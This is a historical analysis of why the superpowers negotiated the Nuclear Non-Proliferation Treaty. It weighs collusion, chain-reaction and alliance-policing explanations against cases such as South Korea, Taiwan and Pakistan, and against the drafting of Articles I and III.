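Moscow's results mirror Washington's, so the superpowers face the same dilemma as the two neighbours. Whatever Moscow does, Washington scores 1 point more by letting its friends arm. If both superpowers reason this way, they end up at −2, with neither ahead and both sets of allies harder to manage. To avoid this, each needs some assurance that the other is holding its own friends back. Article I of the NPT, which bans sharing weapons, looks very much like a written version of that assurance.

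The arrangement depends on two enforcers having a similar stake in the outcome. *Durable institution under fire*, a later assessment that cites Coe and Vaynman, suggests that the treaty's success may therefore have depended on the conditions of its time. Macdonald wonders how long one superpower will keep bearing the burden of enforcement alone.

### France, China and the change of mind

Coe and Vaynman agree that the superpowers could have pushed for a treaty in the 1950s, so they have to explain why the two waited if collusion was so beneficial. Well into the 1960s, each superpower still saw advantages in letting certain clients have nuclear weapons. In this account, they changed their minds because of their dealings with "newly nuclear—and newly obstreperous—allies", meaning France and China. France used its independence to defy Washington within NATO, and China had become Moscow's rival.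 In terms of the table, both superpowers learned that the loss of influence was larger than they had thought.

The historian Leopoldo Nuti, who reviews the article in the forum with Maddux and Macdonald, thinks that Soviet fear of a German bomb and the approach of nuclear parity mattered more than either France or China. Elisabeth Roehrlich, another reviewer, asks where earlier joint efforts fit in, such as creating the IAEA in the mid-1950s. Her question is fair because, by Coe and Vaynman's account, the superpowers still preferred to arm some of their allies in those years.

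Nicholas Miller's *Stopping the Bomb* (2018) offers a rival explanation in which the Soviet Union plays little part. Miller argues that American policy hardened because the Chinese test of 1964 and the Indian test of 1974 convinced officials in Washington that one new nuclear power would set off others. In his account, they could then no longer make exceptions for friends, because each exception would lead more countries to build bombs.

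Coe replied in a roundtable on the book (Saunders, Coe and colleagues 2019) that by the mid-1970s six countries besides the United States had the bomb or had tested a device, yet Washington still stopped most of the others that wanted one. The chain reaction was evidently weak enough to control. Coe argues that the United States still could not let a few friends arm and stop everyone else, because the Soviet Union would have done the same for its own friends. President Kennedy worried that Israel's reactor might lead Egypt to ask Moscow for help with a bomb, and later officials feared that a South Korean bomb would bring a Soviet or Chinese one to North Korea. The Gilpatric Committee, which President Johnson set up to review policy after China's test, concluded that the United States needed Soviet cooperation to prevent proliferation.

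Coe also points out that the change began before China's first nuclear test in October 1964. From 1961 the Kennedy administration discouraged allies from building nuclear weapons, tried to talk France out of its own and tightened American control over the warheads stationed in Europe. This counts against an explanation that starts with the Chinese test. It counts less against the fear of chain reactions as such, because Miller's own evidence shows that some officials already felt it. Kennedy's worry about Egypt is an example of both mechanisms, since an Israeli bomb would have prompted an Egyptian request to Moscow, which would have had to decide whether to grant it.

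### How the superpowers reacted to would-be nuclear states

Coe and Vaynman collected data on how the superpowers reacted when a state failed to join the NPT or to comply with it. If the two were colluding, both should have pressured such states, and neither should have exploited the other's trouble with an ally. They report that the data support these predictions. They also document that the two governments coordinated during and after the treaty negotiations.

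In the roundtable, Coe summarizes the finding that after the mid-1960s the United States opposed nuclear weapons in every state, friendly or not, including states that it suspected of interest but that never started a programme. In passages that Maddux and Macdonald reproduce, the article describes the superpowers responding to suspicious nuclear activity and declining to offer "assistance, reassurance, or any support" to states that wanted the bomb.

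The superpowers' failure to help each other's allies get the bomb is stronger evidence of collusion than their efforts to restrain their own. If each had only been trying to control its own bloc, it would have had no particular reason to refuse help to the other's allies. An American ally that wanted a bomb against American wishes was a natural candidate for Soviet help, and a Soviet ally in the same position was a natural candidate for American help. In some cases, though, a superpower would have held back without any agreement. The Soviet Union was never going to help West Germany get a bomb, whatever the United States did.

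Nuti finds an exception that weakens the claim. The United States used the prospect of nuclear exports to encourage Romania's independence from Moscow, as Eliza Gheorghe's research on the Romanian programme shows. Nuti also objects that the article codes Italy as having supported the treaty early without needing American pressure. Italy fought the treaty hard and did not ratify it until 1975. One miscoded country does not invalidate the data set, but this error makes it look easier to win support for the treaty than it was, and the theory relies on few states having been hard to persuade.

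A larger difficulty is that Washington sometimes opposed a weapons programme without doing much to stop it. The historian Jayita Sarkar, writing in the same roundtable as Coe, lists several cases. In 1966 the Johnson administration decided to take no action over India's nuclear ambitions. After Congress restricted fuel shipments to India in 1978, President Carter issued waivers to keep them going. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Washington needed Pakistan as a base for the war there and stopped pressing it about its bomb. Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, told the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping that the United States still objected but would "set that aside for the time being".

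The Soviet Union treated India similarly. Nuti draws on the historian Balazs Szalontai, who found that Moscow refrained from criticizing India's 1974 test, partly because a nuclear India might help to balance China. In South Asia, then, each superpower overlooked the bomb of a country it found useful, which is roughly the outcome Coe says exceptions lead to. They did so for separate reasons, and neither seems to have been responding to the other. Collusion looks strongest where both governments opposed a particular country getting the bomb and had no more urgent concerns.

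### What the models leave out

Verdier's model gives each country exactly one rival, though India had to think about both China and Pakistan. Everyone in the model also knows how strong each rivalry is, so no government can exaggerate its fears to get a better side deal. South Korea, Taiwan and Japan all had some incentive to exaggerate theirs.

Coe and Vaynman divide states into those with nuclear weapons and those without, which leaves out the position of a country like Japan, which stayed unarmed but kept the ability to build them. Their assumption that only a superpower can stop a determined state is also doubtful, and Nuti cites Israel's air raids on reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. The Iraqi case is a weak counterexample, since Verdier recounts that Iraq responded to the raid with a secret programme that employed 7,000 people. Neither model covers other exporters in much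 depth, although Gheorghe (2019) argues in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* that competition among suppliers largely determines how far nuclear weapons spread.

The most important gap is whether the superpowers needed an agreement at all. In the table of superpower choices, Washington needs a promise from Moscow because letting its friends arm would gain it 3 and lose it only 2. If the loss were 4, the dilemma would disappear. When Moscow held its allies back, Washington would score −1 by letting its friends arm and 0 by restraining them. When Moscow let its allies arm, Washington would score −4 by doing the same and −3 by showing restraint. Washington would therefore hold its allies back whatever Moscow did, and Moscow would do likewise. The two might still want to share the burden of stopping states outside both blocs, but they would not need an agreement about their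 own allies.

Coe and Vaynman explain the change of mind in the 1960s by arguing that nuclear-armed allies turned out to be more trouble than the superpowers had expected. If they were troublesome enough, each superpower would have restrained its own allies whatever the other did, and what looks like collusion was two governments separately acting in their own interest. Kennedy's worry about Egypt suggests that Washington thought Soviet restraint depended on American restraint. The evidence that it actually did is thinner. American records show what officials in Washington expected the Soviet Union to do, and even if the Soviet government would never have given Egypt a bomb, it had no reason to tell them so.

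## The case that each superpower mainly policed its own allies

A superpower could act without its rival's consent to keep its own allies from building the bomb. It supplied many of them with troops, loans, reactors or fuel, and could threaten to stop. On the policing view, this leverage was the main check on proliferation, and talks between Washington and Moscow added little.

Most of the evidence concerns American allies, who were interested in the bomb far more often than Soviet allies were. Lanoszka (2018), in *Atomic Assurance*, counts about thirty states that have at least considered nuclear weapons since 1945. More than half were aligned with the United States, so American protection evidently did not stop them from considering the bomb. Only China, North Korea and Romania had defence treaties with the Soviet Union.

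### A separate American aim

Historians usually explain American strategy in the Cold War by two aims, containing communism and opening markets. Gavin (2015), in *Strategies of Inhibition*, adds a third: to slow, halt and reverse the spread of nuclear weapons, and to limit the damage where that failed. The United States used treaties, security guarantees, sanctions and preventive military action, among other tools, on friends as well as enemies. Containment alone would not explain their use on friends, whose nuclear weapons would have added to the forces facing Moscow. Gavin argues that the United States wanted to protect itself from nuclear attack and keep its freedom of action, and that any new nuclear state, friendly or not, threatened both.

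This gives Washington a reason to restrain its allies whatever Moscow does. But Gavin also treats cooperation with the Soviet Union as a means to the same end.

Critics think Gavin's argument covers too much. Macdonald, in the forum with Maddux, notes that Gavin's list of tools includes civilian nuclear cooperation and the stationing of American nuclear weapons in allied countries, and wonders what would not count as inhibition. Nuti points out that in the late 1950s Washington chose to share some control of its nuclear weapons with NATO allies when it could have worked with Moscow to stop their spread. Sharing became too risky only once Soviet missiles could reach American cities. Lanoszka adds that if Washington had put nonproliferation above everything else, any ally could have extracted favors by hinting that it might build a bomb. Gavin makes a strong case that Washington persistently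 sought to inhibit proliferation, but the priority it gave that aim clearly varied.

### Troops, loans and reactor fuel

According to Lanoszka, if a protector's promise to defend an ally is too firm, the ally may provoke a war and drag the protector in. If the promise is too weak, the ally fears abandonment and may want its own bomb. Treaties are often vague and no court can enforce them, so allies judge the promise by the troops on their soil, who can fight from the first day. Lanoszka argues that these troops reassure allies more than American nuclear weapons do, and that sudden withdrawals set off interest in a bomb. West Germany, for example, joined a short-lived nuclear project with France and Italy after reports in 1956 that Washington planned deep cuts in its army.

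A protector that then threatens to leave altogether may make matters worse. Suppose, for illustration, that an ally values protection at 10 but sees an even chance of losing it anyway. A threat to withdraw protection then puts only 5 at stake, while a threat to cut off loans and reactor fuel worth 6 puts the full 6 at stake, provided the ally expected them to continue. This is roughly why Lanoszka considers economic and technological dependence the best source of leverage, and why it is easier to keep an ally from starting a weapons programme than to make it stop.

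American leverage worked badly on rich allies. Economic sanctions on Japan would have hurt the American economy too, and Washington held back from using its control over nuclear technology to put pressure on Japan. Lanoszka finds that Japan and West Germany joined the NPT largely for domestic political reasons, and both kept the ability to enrich uranium and reprocess fuel. Australia, which had worked towards a bomb, ratified the treaty in 1973 after a change of government, without much American pressure. Gene Gerzhoy, whose work Lanoszka disputes, argues that American threats to abandon West Germany did curb its nuclear ambitions. If Lanoszka is right, the policing view is weakest for the allies that could most easily have built a bomb.

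### South Korea

South Korea comes closest to fitting the theory. In 1970 President Nixon announced that one of the two American divisions there would leave by June 1971, which would cut the American force from 61,000 to about 40,000. South Korea had sent some 50,000 troops to fight beside the Americans in Vietnam, and its leaders had expected this to protect them from such a cut. President Park Chung-hee called the news a "profound shock". In August, Vice President Spiro Agnew told reporters that all American troops would be gone within five years.

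That same month Park's government set up two agencies to study whether to develop nuclear weapons. Lanoszka attributes the decision to the reduction in American troops, because North Korea had already been attacking the South for years and American nuclear weapons were still stationed there. A full weapons programme followed in 1972. According to a secret report released by the National Security Archive (2017), Park reportedly told his scientists to build bombs by 1977.

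South Korea needed plutonium but had no way to make or extract it. By 1974 it had arranged to buy the design of a reprocessing plant from a French company, a fuel fabrication plant from a Belgian one, and a Canadian reactor suited to producing weapons-grade plutonium.

American officials worked out what was happening that winter. By March 1975 the US National Security Council (1975) had concluded that South Korea was in the initial stages of a weapons programme. Nine days later the embassy in Seoul called for "a more explicit course" in the cable *ROK Plans to Develop Nuclear Weapons and Missiles* (1975). The Ford administration then did three things:

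- It threatened to block American government loans for South Korea's second large nuclear power station and later ones. The ambassador, Richard Sneider, also asked whether Seoul was ready to jeopardize its wider partnership with the United States.
- It pressed Canada, France and Belgium to withhold sensitive technology.
- It promised that the remaining troops would stay, and shelved Pentagon plans to rearrange them.

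After South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975, Lodal and Elliott of the National Security Council staff asked Kissinger to choose between pressing Seoul further over the reprocessing plant and relying on the treaty, IAEA safeguards and the exporters' controls. The pressure continued, and the plant project had ended by 1976. History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions* stresses how much the Canadian and French governments contributed. The partners Washington needed were Western exporters, and Moscow played no visible part.

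South Korea was unusually easy to pressure. Its nuclear programme had barely begun, and the United States accounted for most of its debt and trade. Imported energy had risen from less than a tenth of its supply to more than half by the early 1970s, and nuclear power was the way to reduce that dependence. The reactors that suited it best were American and ran on enriched uranium, most of which the United States supplied.

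According to some accounts, Washington also threatened to end the alliance, but these rest on interviews given decades later, and Lanoszka finds no document that confirms them. A British ambassador's note of a talk with Sneider mentions narrower threats to cut off economic aid and remove American nuclear weapons. Lanoszka finds these more believable, since abandoning South Korea would have destabilized the whole region.

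The settlement soon came under strain. Jimmy Carter campaigned in 1976 on bringing the troops home, and in May 1977 he ordered them all out by 1982. Park's government had by then opened an institute for research on reprocessing and nuclear fuel. A CIA report of June 1978 described officials in South Korea's nuclear research community who wanted to keep the weapons option open. Carter eventually gave up the withdrawal, but South Korean scientists still broke safeguards rules in the early 1980s with experiments in plutonium separation and uranium enrichment. This suggests that American pressure closed off the quickest route to a bomb without ending the interest in one, though it doesn't prove that Seoul restarted a weapons programme.

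### Taiwan

Taiwan's government feared China, which now had the bomb, and increasingly feared that the United States would improve relations with China in ways that harmed Taiwan. It began a nuclear weapons programme in 1967 and bought a Canadian research reactor that started up in 1973. The reactor could produce at least 10 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium a year, enough for at least one bomb.

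Taiwan then tried to buy a reprocessing plant from the West German company Uhde. Washington protested to both governments, and Bonn made the company cancel the sale. Taiwan kept promising that its intentions were peaceful but continued the suspicious work. The Carter administration eventually demanded that Taiwan put all its nuclear plants under an agreement with the United States, stop any work that could lead to bomb material and hand over its plutonium. Taiwan gave in, but in 1978 American officials discovered a secret enrichment programme and shut that down too. Taiwan's president complained that the United States treated his country "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate."

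Taiwan's defence treaty with the United States lapsed after Washington recognized China in 1979, and in the 1980s Taiwan's nuclear institute experimented with plutonium again and began building a new laboratory for this work. The institute's deputy director, Chang Hsien-yi, defected and told the Americans about it. Washington no longer had the treaty as leverage, but it forced Taiwan to close the laboratory and then the reactor by threatening to stop supplies of the heavy water on which the reactor ran.

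Nicholas Miller credits sanctions under a 1976 American law, which cut off economic and military aid to countries that traded in enrichment technology outside IAEA rules. In his view, Taiwan stopped once it understood that Congress was serious. Lanoszka objects that the secret enrichment programme came to light within a year of then, and credits American intelligence instead. The two explanations are compatible, since spies found the plants and the threat of losing American supplies got them closed.

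The collusion account does not easily explain the case of Taiwan. The United States restrained its ally because a Taiwanese bomb would have endangered good relations with China, which Washington wanted partly to gain an advantage over the Soviet Union.

### Israel, South Africa and Pakistan

American pressure did not stop every friendly country from getting the bomb. In *Keeping the Bombs in the Basement*, Rabinowitz and Miller (2015) examine Israel, South Africa and Pakistan, which all got it. They argue that Washington tried to stop all three, though many accounts say it hardly tried, and that when it failed, it settled for promises not to test a weapon or declare having one. Nixon reached such an understanding with the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, in 1969, and the Reagan administration later struck similar deals with South Africa and Pakistan.

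On this argument, a secret bomb is less dangerous than an open one. After a test, neighbours know that they face a nuclear rival, and their governments come under pressure to respond. The test also embarrasses a protector that is telling everyone else not to build nuclear weapons. If a country hasn't tested, its neighbours have some doubt about what it has and can more easily put off deciding how to respond.

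Critics reply that this was the least Washington could ask. Macdonald suspects it would have gone further if its partners had been less valuable, for instance by refusing to sell Israel F-4 fighter jets until Israel signed the NPT. Nuti prefers the account in Rabinowitz's earlier book, *Bargaining on Nuclear Tests*, in which American governments put wider strategic interests first and made the deals to limit the embarrassment. Nuti thinks the later article makes American policy look more consistent than it was.

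The argument is hardest to defend in the case of Pakistan. Washington imposed sanctions over Pakistan's nuclear programme in 1977 and 1978 but dropped the issue after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, and the Reagan administration gave Pakistan military aid while the country worked on the bomb. In the roundtable with Saunders and colleagues, Sarkar asks how a policy can count as general if it gives way whenever it conflicts with something more important.

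Rabinowitz and Miller answer that nonproliferation policy "does not end when a state develops a capability", and argue that Washington was still trying to limit the damage in Pakistan. In the roundtable, Miller concedes that enforcement was uneven, but compares it with the years before 1964, when Washington rarely threatened sanctions and considered helping France get the bomb. That comparison is fair, and Pakistan did not test until 1998, after India had tested again. But by then Pakistan had long had the bomb that Washington had set out to prevent. The deals show that the United States cared about nonproliferation but would not risk an important partnership to enforce it.

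### Where dependence should have mattered

If each superpower mainly policed its own allies, efforts to stop proliferation should have been more likely to succeed the more a country depended on its protector, and should have failed where a country depended on neither superpower. On the collusion view, the two should have pooled their efforts against determined states outside both blocs, so a country should not have been free to build nuclear weapons just because it lacked a protector.

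| Country | Hold that a superpower had over it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | American troops, loans, reactors and fuel | Gave up its reprocessing plant |
| Taiwan | American protection, trade and nuclear supplies | Stopped several times under pressure |
| France | Little by the late 1950s, after rapid economic growth | Tested in 1960 |
| India | No alliance with either superpower | Tested in 1974 |
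| Israel | American arms but no defence treaty | Built a bomb and kept it secret |
| Sweden | No alliance with either superpower | Gave up its programme |

The first four cases fit the policing view. Sweden doesn't, because it had no protector when it stopped pursuing nuclear weapons, and the bargain among smaller states explains its decision better. Israel fits only partly. It needed American weapons, but Washington did not take full advantage of that need. Miller also lists Israel among the countries that bought enrichment or reprocessing technology from America's European allies before 1980, and a protector has less leverage over a country that can buy such technology elsewhere.

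Later nuclear weapons programmes fit this view somewhat better. Miller observes that no country firmly aligned with the United States has started one since the late 1970s, though several others have. Lanoszka dates the programmes of two Soviet-aligned countries, Algeria and Romania, to 1983 and 1985. Some of these dates are debatable, but if both superpowers had enforced a joint policy equally, the pattern should have been more even. Separate enforcement, with one superpower having more to withhold from its allies, would produce a pattern like this.

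South Africa is a harder case for the policing view. It had no defence treaty with either superpower, yet in 1977 both acted to stop it from carrying out a nuclear test.

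## How two rivals agreed on one treaty text

Five years before the two governments signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Kennedy administration tried to interest Moscow in joint action to stop China from building a bomb. Kennedy told his National Security Council in January 1963 that the main purpose of the test-ban talks with the Soviet Union was to halt or delay the Chinese programme. The next day Averell Harriman, a senior State Department official, proposed an understanding with Moscow that would cover both Germany and China. With Soviet agreement, Harriman wrote, "together we could compel China to stop nuclear development", if necessary by threatening to destroy the plants. In *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, Burr and Richelson use declassified American records to reconstruct what followed.

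In April the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed ways to put pressure on Beijing, from propaganda and blockades to conventional air strikes and a tactical nuclear weapon. They thought open military force unrealistic, partly because China might not keep to a test ban it had been forced to sign. They believed Soviet cooperation could determine whether pressure led to escalation or "quick acquiescence", but doubted that Moscow would offer it. Arthur Barber, a Pentagon official, nevertheless drafted a plan that began with Soviet persuasion and ended with joint American and Soviet air raids. Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, recorded talk of an "accidental drop" on Chinese nuclear sites in his diary entry on a White House meeting of 21 June. The State Department's published version of the entry omits the passage, according to the National Security Archive's *The Possibility of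 an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014).

Harriman went to Moscow in July with instructions to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev would do neither. He said that China would be more restrained once it had the bomb, because those without it shouted the loudest, and he would not agree to isolate Beijing while France was holding out against the test ban. A Chinese delegation under Deng Xiaoping had just broken off a bitter round of ideological talks with the Soviet leadership, and Burr and Richelson think that Khrushchev could hardly have discussed action against another communist country with the Americans then. Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, had tried to interest the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, in the subject in May and failed. Bundy tried again in September 1964, a few weeks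 before the Chinese test, and failed again.

According to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the Moscow talks, Harriman came to believe that Khrushchev wanted as many countries as possible to sign the test ban so that China would be diplomatically isolated in refusing. The N.Z. Press Association reported that week that the Chinese government's news agency had accused Washington of going "all out to woo Soviet co-operation" against the Chinese bomb.

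American officials were unsure how much the prospect of a Chinese bomb worried Moscow. In September 1963 Thomas Hughes, who ran the State Department's intelligence bureau, reviewed the evidence in *Soviet Attitude Toward Chinese Communist Acquisition of a Nuclear-Weapons Capability* (Hughes 1963). He noted that Khrushchev claimed to be unconcerned and doubted that China would explode a device within a year or two. (China did so fifteen months after Khrushchev's remark.) Hughes suspected that Soviet leaders dreaded a Chinese bomb more than they admitted. The only danger they would acknowledge was that it might lead to a West German one.

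In April 1963 Moscow warned Washington that if the Western powers spread nuclear arms among their allies, it would take matching measures for its own. In August it explained publicly that it could not oppose nuclear weapons for West Germany while supplying them to China. This looks much like the dilemma in Coe and Vaynman's theory, in which each superpower holds back its friends only if the other does. But Hughes found signs that Moscow had tried to obstruct the Chinese bomb since the late 1950s, and it had stopped helping China by 1960. It would probably have refused China the bomb whatever Washington did in Europe, so its warning was at least partly a bluff.

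### The Multilateral Force

When Bundy raised China in May 1963, Dobrynin wanted to talk about the Multilateral Force, an American proposal for a NATO fleet armed with nuclear missiles. In the version discussed that year, 25 surface ships with multinational crews would have carried 200 missiles. The allies would have owned and operated the fleet together, and the United States would have kept a veto over firing.

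Since the mid-1950s the United States had stationed nuclear weapons in allied countries in Western Europe, where they remained formally in American custody. West German forces had the aircraft and missiles to deliver these weapons and trained to use them in case of war. The proposed fleet would have gone further by making West Germany a part-owner of nuclear weapons.

The fleet's keenest supporters, a group in the State Department whom colleagues called the Theologians, hoped it would draw Western Europe together and argued that West Germany would be less likely to want its own bomb if its allies treated it as an equal. Bundy similarly told Dobrynin that the fleet would bind West Germany more closely to NATO and check any "adventurous notions" there. Soviet leaders, however, believed it would give West Germany some control over the use of nuclear weapons.

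The Soviets had some reason to distrust the veto. Walt Rostow, one of the leading Theologians, admitted in a 1966 memo that earlier American statements had implied that a fully united Europe might one day fire the weapons on its own authority. *Working with the Adversary* (McDonnell 2023), a detailed account of the bargaining, quotes the memo. The Americans didn't think Moscow was in a position to complain. In October 1963 Secretary of State Dean Rusk told the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, that a country that had slept with China could not object to the United States "holding the hand of Miss Germany".

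Kennedy was not committed to the fleet. Shortly before Harriman's trip, he asked his advisers about giving it up as part of a nonproliferation agreement, but Rusk objected that too many allies were already involved. After Kennedy's death, Lyndon Johnson kept the project going largely because he misunderstood Kennedy's position. "I thought Kennedy was for it, and it was mine to carry on," he said later. By the end of 1964, Johnson had quietly withdrawn his support.

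Two events in October 1964 changed the negotiations. On the 14th Khrushchev's colleagues removed him from power, and the new leaders soon declared that a NATO nuclear force was incompatible with a nonproliferation treaty. On the 16th China tested its first nuclear bomb. In January 1965 the Gilpatric Committee advised Johnson to press for a treaty without waiting for NATO to decide about the force. It also recommended strong pressure on countries that might not join, including West Germany and Japan.

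### How the wording allowed one arrangement and barred the other

The first American and Soviet drafts, of August and September 1965, were far apart because the two governments defined proliferation differently. Johnson wrote to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that proliferation happened when a country without nuclear weapons acquired its own or gained the right to fire them "without the explicit concurrent decision of an existing nuclear nation". By that definition the fleet would not cause proliferation, since an American would always have to agree before anyone fired. Moscow objected even to giving an alliance that included West Germany a share in owning the weapons.

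Each side narrowed its demands over the following year. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, had proposed in May 1965 that NATO defence ministers meet to discuss nuclear planning in detail. These meetings became the Nuclear Planning Group, which gave West Germany a say in strategy without giving it any nuclear weapons. McNamara hoped that it would end talk of the fleet, and by November Bundy was telling Johnson that the West Germans no longer expected to get one.

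Moscow at first attacked the planning group too. Gromyko complained in December 1965 that it gave the Germans access to nuclear weapons on a "political plane". Six months later Dobrynin indicated that his government could accept consultation in NATO and the American weapons already in West Germany, but not the fleet. William Foster, head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, had by then suggested a formula that would neither expressly permit nor prohibit a shared force, but Moscow found it too vague.

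At a dinner on 10 October 1966, Gromyko told Rusk that the treaty had to bar the transfer of warheads to states without nuclear weapons, to alliances that mixed nuclear and non-nuclear states, and to alliances of non-nuclear states. Rusk drafted a text that met these conditions, and the Soviet government returned it the next month with slight changes. This version became Article I almost word for word.

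Article I forbids a nuclear-weapon state to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to "any recipient whatsoever", directly or indirectly. "Any recipient" covers an alliance as well as a country, so the United States could not hand missiles to a jointly owned fleet even if it kept a veto over firing them. Article II forbids states without nuclear weapons to accept such transfers. But neither article mentions where a nuclear power may station its own weapons, who may own the aircraft that would carry them, or what allies may discuss. American officials argued that no transfer took place while the weapons stayed in American custody, and that the treaty would no longer apply once the United States had decided to go to war.

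For West Germany the practical results were these:

| Arrangement | What West Germany would have | Position under the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| National bomb | Full control | Barred by Article II |
| Multilateral Force | Part-ownership, subject to an American veto | Barred as a transfer to an alliance |
| American bombs for German aircraft | Aircraft and training, but no custody in peacetime | Not mentioned, so allowed in the American reading |
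| Nuclear Planning Group | A voice in NATO planning | Not mentioned, so allowed |
| European federation with the British or French arsenal | A share in a new nuclear state | Allowed in the American reading |

Neither side conceded much in the deal. The United States gave up its plan for a multinational missile fleet, which its president no longer wanted, and the Soviet Union stopped objecting to weapons it had no means of removing. McDonnell argues that the deal was possible because it did not change the balance between the superpowers. Each side could also check that the other was complying, since NATO could hardly have built the fleet in secret.

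From 1958 the two governments stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a permanent ban. American scientists then found that underground tests were easier to hide than they had thought, so Washington asked for more inspections than Moscow would allow. In Vienna in June 1961, Khrushchev offered at most three a year, and that September the Soviet Union resumed testing. Article I needed no inspectors on Soviet or American soil, which must have made it much easier to agree on.

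McDonnell's claim that the deal favoured neither side is harder to test. Soviet leaders had treated the fleet as a serious danger for years, so they saw its disappearance as a real gain. The United States lost mainly in its relations with Bonn.

### The article left blank

On 24 August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the treaty to the disarmament committee in Geneva. Article III contained only its number and subject, because the drafters still had to decide who would inspect the countries that gave up nuclear weapons.

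The difficulty was Euratom, the nuclear organization that France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg had founded in 1957. Euratom had its own inspectors, and its members saw no reason to admit the IAEA as well. Moscow had at first opposed any inspections. According to the National Security Archive, it came to accept them only if they also applied to Euratom, whose members all belonged to NATO. The Soviet objection to exempting Euratom seems reasonable, however good its inspectors were, because West Germany's own allies would have been certifying that it had no bomb.

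American diplomats spent most of 1967 trying to fit the European inspection system inside the international one. The final Article III solved the problem by letting states make their safeguards agreements with the agency "either individually or together with other States". The Euratom countries could therefore negotiate as a group and keep their own inspectors, and the agency would check the results. Moscow got international inspection of West Germany. The Europeans also gained time, because their agreement with the agency was not ready until 1973 and did not take effect until 1977.

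To answer European complaints about unequal inspections, Johnson offered in December 1967 to open American civilian nuclear plants to the agency's inspectors. The Soviet Union made no such concession until 1982.

The two governments put forward identical drafts again on 18 January 1968, this time with Article III filled in. West Germany and the non-aligned countries asked for more changes. On 11 March the two governments submitted a revised text, for the first time as a single joint draft. It made the disarmament clause slightly firmer and allowed for regular review conferences. The Geneva session closed three days later, and the draft went to the UN General Assembly, where it changed a little more before the vote in June.

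One weakness remained after these revisions. As the treaty neared approval, a State Department analyst pointed out that a country could legally reach "nuclear pregnancy", meaning that it could, while under inspection, build up the means to make bomb material, then withdraw and produce weapons quickly. The analyst concluded that the United States would have to keep up its presence around the world so that vulnerable countries never felt they needed nuclear weapons. The treaty would therefore rely on the same guarantees that had restrained American allies before it existed.

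### Handling the allies

Washington had far more trouble with its allies than Moscow did with its own. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's history of the Johnson years lists nine "problem countries" in the last stage of the negotiations. Five of them (Australia, Brazil, Italy, Japan and West Germany) had defence treaties with the United States. Romania was the only Soviet ally on the list.

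West Germany had promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its own territory, so the treaty required less of it than the quarrel suggests. *The Non-Proliferation Treaty and Germany* (1967), a briefing paper written for Johnson's trip to Chancellor Adenauer's funeral, traced German objections to "one basic unspoken consideration": the Germans did not want to renounce nuclear weapons for ever unless there was some prospect that Moscow would stop opposing German reunification. The option of building a bomb was one of the few things they had to bargain with, and the treaty would remove it without giving them anything in return. They also disliked how the text had come about, because if the superpowers could bypass Bonn on this deal, they could do so on others, perhaps at the expense of the American guarantee.

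American officials answered with private assurances. In January 1967 Foster told the West German ambassador that whatever the treaty did not prohibit was permitted. American weapons could therefore remain in Germany, and a future European union could inherit British or French ones. He didn't want the Germans to say this too loudly, because it would provoke the Soviets by drawing attention to weapons aimed at their bloc. The Wilson Center notes that Washington also worked West German suggestions into the draft. Johnson joked that "the Germans had practically written the Treaty as it stands now." These efforts were not enough, and West Germany signed only in November 1969, after a change of government. It ratified the treaty in 1975.

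State Department analysts reported that in Italy "unhappiness over the Treaty runs strong" because it gave countries without the bomb second-class status. Italy did not sign until January 1969. Australia's prime minister objected to giving up the nuclear option for 25 years when nobody could know how the region would develop, and officials at its Atomic Energy Commission were confident that they could build a weapon at short notice. McDonnell says that the superpowers gave their allies "a respectful hearing but not a veto". This is true of the wording of Article I, but the allies could still refuse to sign, and the most important ones held out for a year or more.

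Poland wanted a stricter treaty than the Soviet Union did. McDonnell cites the historian Hal Brands, who argues that Khrushchev softened his opposition to the NATO fleet in March 1963 but that Gromyko failed to tell the Americans. That October, Khrushchev consulted the Polish leader, Władysław Gomułka, about a treaty that would not mention the fleet. Gomułka objected because he feared that West Germany would get access to nuclear weapons through NATO and that the agreement would deepen the quarrel with China. Khrushchev did not go ahead, and his successors took a harder line, partly because of the same pressure from Eastern Europe. Poland thus helped to delay a Soviet compromise for two years or more.

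Romania objected to the treaty for nearly opposite reasons, some of which it shared with Italy. The Romanians asked for firmer commitments to disarm and for guarantees that the nuclear powers would not use their weapons against countries that had none. When the Warsaw Pact met in Sofia in March 1968, the other six members issued a statement supporting the draft. Moscow tolerated Romania's dissent, and Romania still signed the treaty on the first day.

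### China and France, or Germany and parity

The evidence favours Nuti's explanation for the Soviet change of mind, based on Germany and strategic parity, over Coe and Vaynman's, which stresses France and China. Soviet officials had reasons to hide any fear of China from the Americans, so their silence about it proves little, and their bargaining position is better evidence. The three conditions that Gromyko set in October 1966 all concerned alliances and countries without the bomb. None would have restrained China, which had already tested one and was not going to sign. If Moscow had mainly wanted to isolate China, a quick treaty that ignored NATO's proposed nuclear fleet would have served it better, but Moscow refused one after Khrushchev's fall.

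Nuti, in the forum with Maddux and Macdonald, quotes a Soviet diplomat at the United Nations who said that "the treaty is directed against the FRG", or West Germany. The diplomat added that a bomb in India, Pakistan or another neutral country would cause no serious international tension, but a West German one would risk a third world war. Moscow objected to India's criticism of the treaty in 1967 and 1968 largely because West Germany might take up the same arguments.

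The American side is less clear. The Chinese test made proliferation a more urgent concern in Washington. It prompted the Gilpatric Committee, and in December 1964 Johnson told Gromyko that he wanted to keep others from following China's example. This fear of imitation fits Nicholas Miller's chain-reaction explanation better than Coe and Vaynman's, which concerns a superpower's loss of influence over its own allies. For Washington the relevant ally was France, but French defiance within NATO does not figure much in the American side of these exchanges.

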